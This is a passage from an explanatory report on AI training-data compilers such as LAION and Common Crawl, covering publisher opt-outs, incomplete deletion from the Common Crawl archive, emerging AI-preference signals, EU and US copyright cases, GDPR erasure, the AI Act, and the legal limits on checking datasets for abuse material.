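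In their 2021 audit of LAION-400M, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe wrote that closing a dataset after an audit is often "a step backwards", because it does little about the underlying problems. Large companies have private collections that outsiders cannot audit. For example, Google trained models on JFT-300M, a set of more than 300 million images, and Prabhu and Birhane could not find out what "JFT" stood for. If only open compilers face criticism, other compilers may decide it is safer to publish nothing.

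This is a good argument against quiet deletion, but it is weaker when the files themselves cause harm. Each further download of NudeNet gave someone else pictures of abused children, and no benefit to auditors could justify that. For offensive labels or pirated books, a compiler could stop offering the data and still keep a public list of its contents, so people could check whether it included their work.

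Developers may also have learned to disclose less. In February 2023 Meta listed the sources of LLaMA's training data, including Books3. Authors sued Meta that July. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, its paper described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta may have had other reasons to disclose less, such as competition, but an author could not tell from the paper whether Llama 2 had learned from a pirated book.

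## Can publishers get their pages removed from Common Crawl?

Publishers can stop Common Crawl from collecting new pages, but there is no good evidence that it has deleted any publisher's old pages. When a publisher asks for deletion, Common Crawl hides the pages from its search tools but leaves them in the files that AI developers download. The New York Times asked for deletion in 2023, and two American trade bodies made formal demands in 2026.

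### Keeping the crawler out

Common Crawl's *CCBot* page gives the two lines that a publisher adds to a site's robots.txt file to block the crawler:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. A newspaper could write `/recipes/` instead and keep CCBot out of only that section.

Common Crawl chooses to have CCBot obey these lines, but a robots.txt file can't block a crawler. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) covers an American court's ruling that the file isn't the kind of technical barrier that copyright law protects. Common Crawl also rechecks the file only "periodically", and publishers have asked how often that is. Other crawlers sometimes pretend to be CCBot, so Common Crawl publishes the network addresses that the real one uses. A publisher can block CCBot by setting its server to refuse requests from those addresses.

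Publishers can also send legal requests. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing these requests in an Opt-Out Registry because many users of its data did not know about them. By June 2026 the registry included the BBC, the Financial Times, Le Monde and Reuters, and Tobitt counted more than 900 news websites under one entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body.

While Common Crawl was publishing these requests, it was also encouraging websites to stay in its crawl. In 2025, its blog carried a warning that sites that block CCBot may be hiding themselves from AI search, and a separate post titled "Why Your Content Needs to Exist in AI Training Data".

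### Why deletion is harder

Common Crawl packs a month's pages into about 100,000 large WARC files and publishes separate indexes to them, according to its engineer Foppiano's description of the June 2026 crawl. That crawl had 2.10 billion pages, or about 21,000 per file. An index entry gives a page's address, the file it is in, where it starts and how long it is. Researchers can use the index to find and download a single article, while AI developers who want the whole crawl can download the files without it.

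If Common Crawl cut a 20,000-byte article out of the middle of a file, every later page would move up by 20,000 bytes, and thousands of index entries would point to the wrong place. Common Crawl could avoid this by overwriting the article with filler of the same length. But the file's hash would still change, and a researcher trying to repeat an old study would no longer have the same data.

A newspaper's articles are also spread over many files. If a crawl contains $n$ of its pages, and each is equally likely to be in any of the 100,000 files, the share of files with at least one of them is about

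$$1-e^{-n/100{,}000}$$

If pages were spread randomly across the crawl's files, removing 10,000 pages would require Common Crawl to replace 9.5% of the files, or about 9,500. Removing 1,000 pages from each of 900 news sites would require it to replace 99.99%. The real share is probably lower, because Common Crawl sorts addresses by site before dividing them among its machines, which should keep a site's pages closer together.

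This would be a big but feasible job. A cloud computer with a 10-gigabit connection would take about 104 days to copy all 10 pebibytes of the archive, and ten such computers would take about 10 days. Writing the software, checking the results and rebuilding the indexes would take longer, and a small nonprofit might struggle to pay for the whole job.

Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, gives a different reason in *Setting the Record Straight*. He writes that the group cannot edit published files "without breaking their integrity", and that web archives commonly hide pages instead. That is a fair reason for an archive to avoid edits, but it does not make them impossible. Common Crawl's terms of use give it the right to remove any content at any time and for any reason.

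Even if Common Crawl removed all of a publisher's pages from its archive, they would remain in other people's copies and in derivatives such as Google's C4. In 2026 Common Crawl began putting parts of its archive on Hugging Face as well as on Amazon's servers, so it now has a second set of files to remove pages from.

### The first requests

The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its content in July 2023, and Common Crawl agreed. A year later the Danish Rights Alliance, the group that got Books3 taken down, made the same request for Danish publishers. PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor* (2026) reports that in December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that "approximately 50%" of the content had been removed. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that others heard the removal was 50%,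 then 70%, then 80% complete.

BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group, reported the removal of more than 2 million articles, according to *Publishers vs Common Crawl* (2026). That guide is by Digital Applied, a marketing firm, so it is weaker evidence than the lawyer's letter to the Danes.

In November 2025 Alex Reisner, the journalist who had listed the books in Books3, published an investigation of Common Crawl in The Atlantic. Reisner found that articles from The New York Times and the Danish publishers were still in the archive. File dates showed that Common Crawl had not changed any published page file since 2016. Yet a search for nytimes.com on Common Crawl's website could return "no captures", as if the archive had never held the newspaper's pages.

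Skrenta replied the same day that Common Crawl does not lie to publishers. Skrenta wrote that when it gets a request, it leaves the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and makes the old pages inaccessible through its public tools. According to Skrenta, "no captures" reflects how Common Crawl builds its indexes and is not meant as legal confirmation that a page is gone. Skrenta added that nobody at Common Crawl had ever called the removal work "instantaneous or complete", that the group had been open about how hard it was, and that it had cooperated with The New York Times, the Danish Rights Alliance and others as far as was technically possible.

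The dates on the files are strong evidence against the removal figures. Amazon's storage system gives a file a new date whenever someone replaces it, so Common Crawl could not have removed half of the Danish articles from its page files without changing their dates. The process Skrenta describes also fits Reisner's finding, because it does not change those files.

The lawyer's 50% must therefore have measured something else, perhaps the share of addresses that Common Crawl had hidden from its indexes. Skrenta did not explain the figure. Neither 50% nor 80% is a claim of complete removal, but a publisher who heard "removed" and then searched and found nothing would reasonably have believed that the pages were gone. The evidence shows that publishers got the wrong idea about whether their pages had been removed. It does not show that the staff meant to deceive anyone, since they may have thought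 of hiding pages as removing them.

### Does Common Crawl go behind paywalls?

Reisner also reported that the archive held millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for. Skrenta answered that CCBot collects only publicly accessible pages, never logs in, and doesn't use methods designed to get around access restrictions.

Both accounts can be true because of the way many newspapers build their paywalls. The newspaper's server sends every visitor the whole article, along with a small program that runs in the browser and covers the text if the reader doesn't subscribe. CCBot saves what the server sends but never runs the program, so it gets the full article. It copies text that the newspaper meant only for subscribers, without breaking into anything.

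Some newspapers check for a subscription on the server and send non-subscribers, including CCBot, only the opening paragraphs. Publishers whose paywalls send the full text to everyone could switch to this method, although many want search engines to read the full text and would have to let those crawlers through separately. Common Crawl's statement that it does not scrape paywalled material is accurate only for server-side paywalls. For other paywalls it is misleading, since most readers would take "paywalled" to mean an article they cannot read without paying.

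### The letters of 2026

On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance wrote to Skrenta at Common Crawl. Its *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026) reports that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, without success. The alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' content promptly on request, change its terms of use to ban using the archive for AI, and state clearly that it does not own the pages and cannot license them.

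It also criticised the registry because the link to it was one of 27 at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page, and the page had no instruction telling developers not to use the listed sites' content. This is probably the easiest complaint to fix, since Common Crawl could add a clear instruction and publish the list in a convenient format with little work. Developers already filter the archive before training on it, and every page is stored with its address, so a short program could remove all pages from the listed sites, though developers could still knowingly ignore the instruction.

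The alliance's argument about Common Crawl's terms of use is weaker. The terms require users to cover Common Crawl's legal costs if their AI work leads to a claim. The alliance reads this requirement as a tacit admission that such work is unlawful, but organisations routinely ask for this kind of protection against claims they expect to defeat.

Twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, joined the opt-out through this letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Their list goes well beyond news sites to include Allrecipes, Guns & Ammo, and Fandom, which hosts fan encyclopaedias that volunteers write, mostly under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text. An opt-out shows what a site's owner wants, which may differ from what its writers want.

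Digital Content Next (DCN), another American trade body, went further in June by sending a cease and desist letter, a lawyer's demand that usually comes before any lawsuit. DCN told Common Crawl to stop collecting, keeping or sharing its members' protected content and to remove existing copies. Tobitt quotes its central argument that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that Common Crawl should have asked before copying and publishers should not have to find it and object. DCN's lawyers also said that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was removing content, but then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. They were considering whether such statements were fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. That claim would not depend on whether copying web pages is lawful, and Reisner's evidence would be directly relevant to it.

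Skrenta declined to comment on DCN's letter. In a general update that week, *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) wrote that Common Crawl was continuing to "refine and develop" the registry. Common Crawl has kept releasing monthly crawls, including one of 2.16 billion pages for October. Its blog had no post about either letter by November.

No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists many cases and shows that publishers have mostly sued AI developers, which have far more money. The closest comparison is a suit that The New York Times and several regional newspapers brought in the autumn of 2026 against Brave Software, which makes a browser and a search engine. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that they accuse Brave of acting as a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI companies for training.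 Common Crawl gives its data away, so a win against Brave would support only part of a case against Common Crawl.

### How many websites restrict crawlers

The best-known study of website restrictions is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. It traced changes to the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 websites whose pages are in C4 and two other training datasets made from Common Crawl. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions grew to cover about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

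The gap between 5% and 28% suggests that large, active sites such as newspapers were the first to restrict crawlers, while most small sites did nothing. The 45% figure matters less in practice because a crawler can't act on legal prose. All three figures measure how much of C4's text a crawler that follows sites' restrictions could no longer collect. They don't mean that any text was removed from C4, which developers can still download.

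In 2026, Thunderbit, which sells scraping software, surveyed popular websites and found that 75.7% of the robots.txt files it examined had no rules about AI. Another 17.8% had rules written by the site's owners, and 4.5% used a ready-made template from Cloudflare. More popular sites were about as likely to have a policy as less popular ones. The survey counted sites while *Consent in Crisis* measured text, so comparing them can't show whether restrictions have grown since 2024.

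Common Crawl's monthly crawls averaged 2.48 billion pages from August to October 2025 and 2.16 billion in the same months of 2026, a fall of 13%. Publishers blocking its crawler, CCBot, may have contributed, but Common Crawl decides how many pages to fetch and had more than a trillion addresses to choose from. When a newspaper blocks CCBot, the crawler can fetch other pages instead. Opt-outs are therefore more likely to change what the archive contains than how big it is, leaving it with fewer professional news articles and more of everything else.

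Blocking may also reduce a publisher's traffic. PPC Land cites research from early 2026 in which publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost 23.1% of their monthly visits, while AI systems cited them about as often as before. Sites often block several crawlers at once, so a publisher can't infer from this what blocking only CCBot would do.

### A common signal for AI preferences

A robots.txt file controls which crawlers may visit a site, but not what happens to the pages afterwards. A newspaper may be happy for historians to study its articles but unwilling to have chatbots trained on them. It can't use robots.txt to allow Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, for only one of these purposes, because CCBot collects one archive for everybody.

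The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in January 2025 to solve this problem. The group expected to finish by September, but when its chairs asked for final comments that month, members raised such basic objections that they had to start rethinking the draft. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains that one objection was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI at nearly every step, so a site that refused "AI" might drop out of search results.

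The group therefore considered preferences based on purpose, and its draft's editors proposed separate ones for training large models, showing AI-generated output to users, and search. By March 2026, the group had removed the preference about AI output because it was too contentious. According to the IETF minutes for that month, some members also feared that search engines would make sites accept training in order to appear in search results.

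Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, set out the August version. It has two categories, and a site that welcomes search engines but refuses training would write:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies. If a site makes no statement, its preference is "unknown", and the draft does not specify what a developer should do then. This omission matters a great deal if three-quarters of sites make no statement. DCN would treat an unknown preference as a refusal, while Common Crawl collects any page whose owner has not objected.

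Keller and Thomson warn that the group has not agreed on the text, and that preferences "are not a security mechanism". Whoever receives a preference decides whether to follow it.

In late October 2026 four large developers backed a simpler plan. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes that robots.txt files use a name that stands for AI training where they now name a crawler. A site could then refuse all participating companies without listing each company's crawler. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, writes that Kelley works at Anthropic and that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also promised support. The plan is an individual proposal, which the IETF has not adopted as a standard.

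The companies will not all apply it in the same way or at the same time. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and promises a start "in the coming months". Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that the signal will also stop Google's Gemini from using a page to support its answers. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose their protection unless they switch.

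Common Crawl is not one of the four companies, and the pages in its archive do not automatically carry a signal aimed at developers. Suppose a newspaper adopts the signal in 2027 and a developer then trains on a crawl from 2021. To honor the signal, the developer would have to check the newspaper's current robots.txt file and drop its pages, because the 2021 file does not contain the signal. Developers who use Common Crawl's plain-text files would have to check separately even for new pages, since those files contain only the words on the page. The pledges will help publishers much more if the companies also apply them to data from compilers.

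### The cost to research and archives

Longpre and colleagues warned that closing the web to crawlers would hurt academic and non-commercial work as well as AI companies. Common Crawl makes the same case. Skrenta wrote that tens of thousands of papers and public-interest projects have relied on the archive, many of them "entirely unrelated to artificial intelligence". Common Crawl told the British government that people use it to monitor misinformation, follow public health trends and help with disaster response. One recent project used the archive to check whether 240 leading websites had enough colour contrast for people with poor eyesight.

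The archive is also one of the few ways to study ordinary websites. Thom Vaughan, Common Crawl's principal engineer, points out in *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) that most measurements of the web cover only the biggest sites and miss small businesses, personal blogs and parish councils.

A newspaper that blocks CCBot withholds its future articles from all these uses. But Common Crawl could support research without offering the same files to AI companies unconditionally. For instance, it could keep objecting publishers' pages in a separate collection for approved researchers. That would make the archive less open, and someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

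A signal that states which uses a publisher allows could do less damage than a block, because a newspaper could refuse training and still let CCBot in. Publishers will only take that option if they trust developers to respect the signal after the pages have been copied. Many will probably prefer to block the crawler after being told that Common Crawl had removed pages that were still in its archive.

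## What do copyright, data protection and AI law ask of a nonprofit compiler?

European law asks less of a nonprofit compiler than of the companies that train on its data. Two Hamburg courts have ruled that LAION could lawfully copy a photographer's picture while building LAION-5B, although Germany's highest civil court has yet to decide the case. EU data protection law does require compilers to erase some personal data, but the EU's AI Act puts hardly any duties on a compiler that trains no model. In the United States, no court appears to have ruled on whether a compiler may copy web pages and give them away. (Criminal law on abuse images is a separate matter, and much stricter.)

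### The photograph in Kneschke v. LAION

In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his photographs in a LAION dataset and asked LAION to remove them, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). LAION answered that it held only links to images on the public web, not copies. Kneschke then sued over one photograph.

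LAION's answer was true of the finished dataset, but it left out that LAION had to download each picture to check whether the caption fitted. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded a watermarked preview of Kneschke's photograph from the website of the agency that sold licences for it. This created a copy without Kneschke's consent. He asked the court to forbid LAION from copying the photograph for training datasets again, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

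LAION first argued that the copy was too brief to count, because its software deleted each picture after the check. EU law allows temporary copies that are a by-product of a technical process, such as those a web browser makes. The Hamburg Regional Court rejected LAION's argument in September 2024 (Pukas and Nordemann, 2024, *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way*). LAION had fetched the picture on purpose to analyse it, and had not told the court how long it kept the copy. It therefore needed an exception to copyright.

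### Two exceptions for text and data mining

A 2019 EU directive created two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and correlations. Germany put both exceptions into its Copyright Act.

| | Research exception | General exception |
|---|---|---|
| Article of the EU directive | 3 | 4 |
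| Section of the German act | 60d | 44b |
| Who may copy | Mainly noncommercial research organisations | Anyone |
| Can a rights holder opt out? | No | Yes, in machine-readable form if the work is online |
| Payment to the rights holder | None | None |

The Regional Court decided the case on the research exception. It reasoned that research includes preparatory steps such as compiling a dataset, which may not produce knowledge by itself but is needed for later work that does. LAION had published its dataset free for researchers to use, and the court found it irrelevant that companies also trained on it.

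A research organisation loses the exception if it works with a company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke pointed to two LAION members who worked for an AI company, and to a 2021 chat in which a LAION co-founder apparently agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The court found that neither showed decisive influence. The test is lenient, because a compiler can take a company's money, and perhaps even give it data early, without losing the exception. Under the same test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's donations to Common Crawl would matter only if they came with control.

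On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. The court explains in its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), that LAION could rely on both exceptions. Checking whether a caption fits a picture is an automated analysis that produces information about whether the two belong together.

Kneschke argued that the exceptions were never meant for AI, since developers want to use the creative content of pictures to make competing ones. In reply, the Regional Court distinguished building a dataset from training a model on it and from making new pictures with the model. When a compiler builds the dataset, nobody can know how well the training will go or what the model will produce. The Higher Regional Court also ruled only on the dataset and did not decide whether training itself counts as text and data mining.

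Other courts are still working out what the general exception covers. In 2025, a Munich court ruled in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI that the exception covers copying to create training data but not copying during the training itself, according to the headnotes published by Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025).

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) takes a more generous view of training. An advocate general advises the EU's Court of Justice, which is free to disagree. Szpunar provisionally considers that training a language model involves copying, but that it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rights holders. He also considers the question hypothetical in the case before the court, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, so the court may not answer it. The compiler is in a good position either way,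 because even the Munich court accepted copying to create the data.

### Why a plain-language opt-out did not count

Since at least January 2021, the photo agency's terms, written in ordinary English, had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on its website for any purpose. Under the general exception, an opt-out for an online work is valid only if it is machine-readable, and the two Hamburg courts disagreed about what "machine-readable" means.

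The Regional Court thought the agency's sentence probably counted as a valid opt-out. It noted that software can now understand ordinary language and that, under the AI Act, developers are expected to use state-of-the-art technology to find opt-outs. The court wrote that it would be odd to let developers build ever better models for reading text under this exception and then excuse them from using those models to read opt-outs. But it did not have to decide whether the sentence was valid, because nobody can opt out of the research exception.

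The Higher Regional Court took a stricter view. It held that software must be able to interpret a sentence as an instruction not to use the content, not just save it, as any crawler can. *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that LAION had to prove there was no valid opt-out, but Kneschke first had to show what the opt-out looked like and why a machine could read it. He had not shown that software in 2021 could understand such a sentence, and the court noted that generative AI systems with this ability came out only at the end of 2022.

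LAION's software could compare captions with pictures, and the Regional Court had counted this against LAION. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the Higher Regional Court answered that this ability did not mean the software could evaluate long terms of use. That seems right, because CLIP scores how similar a picture and a short caption are and was not built to work out what a contract forbids.

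The ruling depends heavily on what software could understand at the time. An ordinary chatbot in 2026 can read the agency's sentence and explain what it forbids, so a compiler that ignored the same sentence today might lose on this point. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the agency also had not mentioned text and data mining, so a machine would have had to infer that the ban covered it. A photographer is therefore safer using robots.txt or a similar code and also naming text and data mining in the written terms.

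### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, as CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reports. At the hearing, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said it did not matter whether anyone had later trained a model on the picture. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that Kneschke's lawyer said data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

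Kneschke's lawyer has a weak argument under the German act, which defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works, but could still argue that this wording goes further than the EU directive. If the judges think the directive is unclear on a point that matters, they must ask the EU Court of Justice before deciding, which could take a long time.

The Federal Court had not ruled by early December. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives 17 December as the date for the court's decision.

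### Does the research exception defeat opt-outs?

If a photographer adds a tag to a website's code that validly forbids text and data mining, a company that wants to train an image generator may not copy the pictures under the general exception. A nonprofit compiler may still copy them under the research exception, check the captions and publish the links in a list that the company can then download.

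Rights holders can fairly say that this makes their opt-out nearly useless. The EU let them refuse commercial mining, but their pictures have ended up in a commercial model's training data anyway, without payment. The Higher Regional Court wrote that the lack of payment follows from the legislature's decision, which copyright associations have sharply criticised.

The Hamburg courts thought LAION was using the exception as intended. Lawmakers deliberately gave rights holders no veto over research, and researchers usually publish their results. The Higher Regional Court thought LAION's open-source approach inherently lets companies use the results too. If a compiler lost its research status whenever a company used its data, it could only share the data privately, and most researchers would lose access. The Regional Court added that people could use the results of almost any data mining to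 train AI, so banning mining for that reason would leave nothing of the exception.

The courts have the better argument about datasets of links. A company that uses LAION's list must still download the photograph from the photographer's website, which makes a new copy. LAION's research status does not pass to the company, which has to rely on the general exception and therefore still has to respect the opt-out. The opt-out is hard to enforce, though, because the photographer has no easy way to find out who downloaded the picture, and a developer that trained its model outside Europe may argue that EU copyright law does not apply.

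The ruling offers much less protection for datasets that contain copies of works than for datasets of links. Both exceptions allow people to make copies, but EU law treats making works available to the public as a separate right. The German research exception lets an organisation share its copies only with a limited group for joint research, or with people who check the quality of the research. LAION published links, and EU courts have generally allowed links to pictures that their owners put freely online. CMS warns that a court might decide differently about a dataset that stores the works permanently. Common Crawl gives full copies of web pages to anyone, so a European nonprofit that did the same would need another legal basis for sharing them.

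A compiler must also have lawful access to what it copies. LAION had lawful access to the agency's preview picture because anyone could view it. In 2026, a Munich court found that the AI music company Suno lacked lawful access because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions (The Freelance, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). Common Crawl's crawler is somewhere in between when it saves articles from newspapers whose paywalls work only in the browser, since it bypasses no restriction but still collects text meant for subscribers.

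### Fair use and supplier liability in the United States

American copyright law has no special exception for data mining, so a compiler would have to rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

Some fair use factors favour Common Crawl and others weigh against it. It charges nothing and supports a great deal of research, which helps on the purpose factor. Much of what it copies is factual, which helps a little. But it copies whole pages, and publishers now sell AI companies licences for the same articles.

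Being a nonprofit does not by itself make a compiler's copying fair use. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a federal appeals court accepted that the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books was noncommercial, but still ruled that it was not fair use because the free copies replaced the publishers' own. Common Crawl can argue that nobody reads its crawl files instead of a news site, but the files are a much better substitute for a licence to train AI.

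It is uncertain whether that kind of harm counts. In two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, federal judges ruled that training on books was fair use, and neither judge counted lost fees for training licences as harm to the market. Common Crawl would cite both decisions. But both cases concerned developers, and the judge in the Anthropic case held separately that building the company's library of pirated books was not fair use. A court could likewise find that a developer's training is lawful but the compiler's copying and distribution are not.

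A compiler like LAION would probably do better in an American court. Courts there have allowed search engines to copy pictures to index them, and LAION kept less than a search engine does, since it published no thumbnails.

Publishers could also argue that a compiler is responsible for infringement by the developers it supplies. This claim fails if the developers' training was fair use, because then they did not infringe. It also requires that the compiler intended the infringement. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough.

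Such a claim against Common Crawl would be hard to win because its data has many uses that nobody objects to. Publishers would no doubt quote its blog post urging websites to be in AI training data. The developer who released Books3 for training language models would be in a much weaker position.

The amounts at stake could ruin a small organisation. For works registered in time, a rights holder can usually ask for at least $750 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A successful claim over 10,000 separately registered works would therefore cost at least

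$$10{,}000\times \$750=\$7.5\text{ million}$$

A court must waive statutory damages for a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution that had good reason to believe its copying was fair use. Common Crawl could claim to be an archive. But the waiver applies to making copies and does not mention distributing them, and publishers object mostly to the distribution.

### What the suits against Brave test

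The New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan on 2 November 2026. Three regional newspapers, the Orlando Sentinel, the Chicago Tribune and the New York Daily News, brought a second case that day. They accuse Brave of copying their articles and bypassing their paywalls (Katz, 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*).

Brave's crawler copies pages into a search index, which held more than 30 billion pages according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). Brave charges AI companies $5 per 1,000 searches of the index. It says it only does what every search engine does.

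The newspapers have sued the supplier, Brave, but not its customers. Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) reports that the Times complaint names Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as recipients of the articles, but not as defendants. The Daily News complaint compares Brave to a burglar who takes the articles and a "fence" who sells them on. If the court accepts that comparison, it could hold a supplier liable for its own copying and selling without deciding whether any customer's AI model was lawful. A compiler could then be liable even if AI developers win their own cases.

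Brave's defence will also test how far the protection for search engines extends. Courts have favoured search engines partly because they help people find the original page. But a company that supplies long extracts to a chatbot may leave readers with no reason to visit the newspaper's site.

But Brave is a venture-backed company that, according to the complaint, had more than $100 million in revenue last year. If the newspapers win mainly because Brave sold their work, Common Crawl can easily distinguish itself, because it gives its data away. If they win because supplying whole articles to AI companies destroys the market for licences, the same reasoning could apply to Common Crawl, since a free supply undercuts that market even more than a cheap one. A victory for Brave might not help Common Crawl much, because Common Crawl does not run a search engine for readers.

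### Erasure under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to LAION because LAION is based in Germany. The law covers any information about an identifiable person, so a link and a caption can be personal data even if the compiler keeps no copy of the picture. The caption that gave two Australian boys' full names and their preschool is a clear example.

Under Article 17, a person can require an organisation to erase such data "without undue delay" on several grounds, including that the organisation had no lawful basis for using it, or that the person objects and the organisation has no overriding reason to keep it. Scientific research is exempt only where erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. LAION could hardly claim that removing one family photograph from more than five billion records would have that effect.

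Under Article 17, an organisation that has made a person's data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who use the data that the person wants links and copies erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. People could download the original LAION-5B without giving a name, so a public notice was about the best LAION could do. It could reasonably be expected to write to users of Re-LAION-5B, because it has their contact details.

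The Hamburg data protection commissioner played a part in the December 2023 withdrawal, but its extent is unclear. LAION reported a discussion with the commissioner but mentioned no order or fine, so the commissioner may only have given advice. European universities and companies that had downloaded the abuse images also had a duty to delete them, since each was responsible for its own copy.

The right to erasure works poorly for people who don't know they are in a dataset. The GDPR normally requires an organisation to inform people when it gets their data from another source, but it can publish a general notice instead if informing each person would take disproportionate effort. Contacting everyone in five billion pictures plainly would.

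How the GDPR applies to Common Crawl is less clear. An organisation outside the EU has to comply if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Common Crawl offers its archive to everyone, including Europeans, but most people whose names appear in it have never used it. If the GDPR does require Common Crawl to erase data, its practice of hiding pages from its search tools would probably not be enough.

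### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models, and a dataset is neither. The Act's main duties on training data fall on providers of general-purpose models. A provider is a company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

| Duty | Provider of a general-purpose model | Compiler that trains no model |
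|---|---|---|
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Yes | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | No |
| Keep technical documentation of the model | Yes, except for most open-source models | No |
| Answer to the European Commission under the AI Act | Yes | No |
| Erase personal data under the GDPR | Yes | Yes |

The first three duties took effect in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, restrict a model's sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source developers still have to publish a summary and have a copyright policy.

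A compiler that also releases a general-purpose model, as NVIDIA does, has these duties because of the model. LAION has trained models too, but mostly ones like CLIP, which match pictures with text. These probably wouldn't count as general-purpose, because the Commission's guidelines on that term focus on models that generate text, images or video.

The AI Act comes closest to regulating compilers in its rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A firm that supplies components for such a system must give the system's maker the necessary information and help. But the act exempts suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence, and its preamble only encourages them to document their work. An open dataset would probably qualify for the exemption, if it counts as a component.

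This leaves a gap in how opt-outs work, because the developer must find and respect them, but the compiler is the one who visited the websites. Developers who sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to follow robots.txt when they crawl the web or have someone crawl it for them. A developer who downloads a finished dataset can argue that it has done neither. The developer still has to comply with copyright law, but LAION's records have no field for opt-outs, so it would have to check each picture's website for one.

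## Who may check training data for abuse material, and who must?

American law does not require anyone to search training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and it allows very few people to keep or view what a search finds. Compilers can still lawfully check their data by comparing its hashes with those of known abuse images, but they need help from an organisation that has those hashes. In 2026 the United Kingdom created a power to protect people who test whether AI models can make this material, but it probably doesn't cover people who check datasets.

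### Why good intentions are not a defence

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries. In 2018, 16 countries had no specific law against it, and another 38 had laws that did not ban possession, according to the Stanford lecture *Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (Stamos, 2026).

In the United States, anyone who knowingly possesses images of child sexual abuse, or opens a link to view them, commits a federal crime. In *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told Douek and Stamos that possessing real abuse images is "practically a strict liability offense". Prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the images, but they don't have to prove a bad motive.

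There is a narrow defence for people who act quickly. Under the U.S. Code (2020), it covers someone who had fewer than three items, let nobody but the police see them, and promptly took steps to destroy them or reported them. A large image dataset will usually exceed that limit. Stanford found 551 suspected and 172 validated abuse images per billion links in LAION-5B. At those rates, we would expect a random selection of its pictures to include three abuse images once it reached

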